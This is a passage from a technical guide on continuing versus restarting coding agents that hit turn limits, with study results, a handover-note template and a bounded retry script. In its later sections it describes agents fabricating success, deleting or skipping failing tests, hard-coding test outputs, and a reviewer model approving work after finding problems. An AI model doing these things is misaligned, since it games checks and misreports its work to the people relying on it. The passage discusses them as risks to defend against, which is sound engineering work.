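In the largest comparison, continuing a run usually worked better than restarting it. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs to estimate what happens if a harness abandons unpromising runs after 20,000 tokens and starts again, with the same total allowance for both policies. In one setting, with 75,000 tokens per task, continuing solved 28.7 percent of tasks and restarting solved 20.7 percent. Continuing did better in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, allowance and stopping rule.

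Restarting did worse because the second attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the project again. The harness also couldn't choose the right runs to abandon. When two attempts at the same task ended differently, the predictions made at 20,000 tokens favored the successful one about half the time, which is no better than chance.

A run that reaches its turn limit has already used its first allowance, so a fresh attempt doesn't have that handicap if it gets as many new turns as a resumed run would. The result is therefore a good reason not to abandon runs early, but a weak reason to resume a run that has used all its turns.

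Shen and colleagues found that fresh runs from certain restart points did better than continuing, but locating those points took hundreds of trial runs per failure, which is impractical for a team. They also tested a simpler method, in which a language model reads the transcript and marks the first mistake, and the agent restarts from there. They estimated that this would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on which model judged the transcript. Two of the four judges marked a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. The decision to restart should therefore be based on test results and the state of the files, and not only on a model's opinion of the transcript.

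### What to carry into a fresh attempt

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped runs that a small model predicted would fail and restarted each task with a fresh context and a full allowance. With Qwen3.6-27B, restarting from nothing raised the solve rate only from 66.6 to 66.8 percent. When the new agent could also inspect the old edits and choose whether to apply them, the rate rose to 71.8 percent. Token use increased by 18 percent without the old edits and by 44 percent with them.

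The old edits were switched off at the start, and the prompt described them as unverified. This may explain why Graviet and Shah got the opposite result when they had new agents start directly from half-finished work. On five command-line tasks, those agents succeeded in 6 of 25 trials, compared with 17 for fresh attempts with the same total token budget. The new agents often kept building on a wrong solution already in the files. They also had to work out what the previous agent had been doing.

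A note can reduce the work a new agent has to do when it takes over an unfinished task. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted agents on 75 SWE-bench tasks and had new agents take over the same files with different amounts of explanation. When the same model took over, the median number of recorded actions and results fell from 99 with files alone to 55 with a structured note. The solve rate rose from 46.4 to 50.8 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. The full record of the earlier run reduced the median to 41, but the first prompt was almost nine times as long as with the structured note.

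Researchers interrupted coding agents at chosen moments, and in 61 of the 181 resulting states, the files already contained a working fix. The share may be different for agents stopped by a turn limit, but the result is still a good reason to run the tests before starting another attempt.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2026) compared several kinds of note. The researchers retried 181 failed repairs by GPT-5.4 mini, each from the original files.

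| Added to the retry | Passed the target tests | Successful retries that broke other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 3 of 54 |
| Shortened transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 3 of 67 |
| Automatic digest of the test results | 35.4% | 9 of 64 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 16 of 72 |

None of the differences in the middle column is statistically significant. The last column suggests that an agent shown how its last patch failed may aim too narrowly at the failed tests, although the numbers are small. Each attempt was also limited to eight model responses, far fewer than most coding agents get.

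A record of failed attempts can make weaker models perform worse. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that small models repeated a failed program almost unchanged in 33 to 68 percent of retries when they could see it, but in only 2 to 14 percent when they couldn't. The smallest models solved fewer tasks as a result. The difference in solve rate had nearly disappeared at seven billion parameters, so this is a weak argument against giving current large models notes on failed attempts.

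*LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test of agents on visual puzzles, provides stronger evidence that a note can pass a wrong diagnosis to the next attempt. In one puzzle, agents failed because they had used up the free holes for parking bolts. They wrote 24 summaries for their next attempt, and in every one they blamed problems with carrying out or observing a move instead. Fifteen summaries included instructions to continue or retest the old plan, and none included a different plan.

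### Reserving turns for a handover note

An agent that has used its last turn can't write a note, so the team has to set some turns aside. Dividing the allowance between two calls is safer than relying on a warning near the end. For the nightly job, the working run could get 115 turns and $9, leaving five turns and $1 for a second call that resumes the session and asks only for a report:

```
note_options = ClaudeAgentOptions(
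    resume=session_id,
    max_turns=5,
    max_budget_usd=1.00,
    permission_mode="dontAsk",
    allowed_tools=["Read"],
    disallowed_tools=["Edit", "Write", "Bash"],
)
```

After 115 turns, the history is about 190,000 tokens long, so reading it once costs about $0.06 from the cache or $0.56 without it. The team should test whether the $1 limit includes what the session spent earlier. The script also needs its own timer, set a few minutes below the job's 75-minute limit, because it can't make a second call once GitHub has stopped the job.

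The agent shouldn't write the whole note. In *Failure as a Process*, failing agents often made up a success, and 84 percent of these fabrications began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. The script can record the test results and changed files itself, much as KC and Budathoki filled some fields of their structured notes from the logs.

Suppose the invented run on `dates.py` had no loop detector and reached its limit. The note could look like this:

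```
TASK
Make test_meeting_time pass without changing any tests.

RECORDED BY THE SCRIPT
Stopped:   turn limit, after 115 turns
Tests:     41 pass, 1 fails: "expected 14:00, got 15:00"
Command:   pytest tests/test_dates.py
Changed:   dates.py (saved in attempt-1.patch)
Files now: restored to the original commit

WRITTEN BY THE AGENT, NOT VERIFIED
Tried:     Converting to local time. The test got 15:00.
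           Ignoring the time zone. The test got 11:00.
Guess:     dates.py uses the wrong time zone.
Unchecked: Which time zone the test sets.
Next step: Print the test's time zone before editing anything.
```

The note records the results of both failed edits but leaves out the reasoning behind those edits. It labels the diagnosis as a guess, and the next step is a check that could disprove that guess. A person can read the note in under a minute and correct it before another agent starts.

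### Scripts that restart the agent until a check passes

Some developers automate the fresh start. A script runs the agent, checks the result and, if the check fails, starts the agent again with a new context. Anthropic mentions the "Ralph Wiggum" method, which uses hooks or scripts to keep an agent working in repeated cycles. For the nightly job, a limited version could work like this:

```
for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
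    restore the original files
    run the agent on the task and notes (60 turns, $3)
    copy its source changes, but not its tests, to a clean checkout
    if the full test suite passes there:
        open a pull request and stop
    save the patch and add a note
send the notes and patches to a person
```

Each attempt starts without the previous one's long history, and a wrong idea in the first attempt doesn't have to affect the second. At the earlier prices, three runs of 60 turns cost about $4.00 in input, slightly less than one run of 120. The notes also cost money, so the script should stop at the job's $10 total even if attempts remain.

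Scripts like this also help when the agent's program crashes. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes Codex playing games for many hours under a supervisor program. If Codex exits unexpectedly or shows no activity for more than 30 minutes, the supervisor starts a new conversation and keeps the files, up to ten times per game.

The outer limit matters because some tasks keep failing. Ye and colleagues retried each of their 181 failures five times, once with each kind of note. If the retries had been independent, only about 19 would have failed all five, but 63 did. The attempt count and the script should be stored where the agent can't edit them.

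The check needs the same protection. An agent told to continue until the tests pass can delete the failing test, mark it as skipped, or change the expected time from 14:00 to 15:00. Ye and colleagues made the test files read-only and looked for added settings or modules that could interfere with the test program. The script above runs the original tests in a clean checkout, which gives similar protection as long as it also leaves out the agent's changes to the test settings. Running the full suite catches repairs that break something else.

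An agent can still write code that returns 14:00 only for the input in the test, so a person should review the patch before merging it. A second model can help with the review but shouldn't be the only check. In early runs of Anthropic's harness, Claude found real problems as a reviewer, then dismissed them and approved the work.

### A decision rule

When a run reaches its limit, save the patch, the transcript and the session ID, then go through these steps in order:

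1. Run the original tests on the saved files. If they all pass, send the patch for review.
2. If the agent needs a permission, a missing service or a decision about the requirements, hand over to a person. More turns won't supply any of these.
3. If the last quarter of the run made progress that a program can measure, such as more passing tests or fewer files left to change, resume the session once with up to half the original number of turns. Compact first if the context is nearly full.
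4. Otherwise, restore the original files and start one fresh run with a short note. Offer the old patch as something the agent may inspect, but don't apply it.
5. If that run also reaches its limit, give both notes and both patches to a person.

The `dates.py` run reaches step 4. Its number of passing tests stayed at 41 throughout, so it should start fresh and check the test's time zone first.
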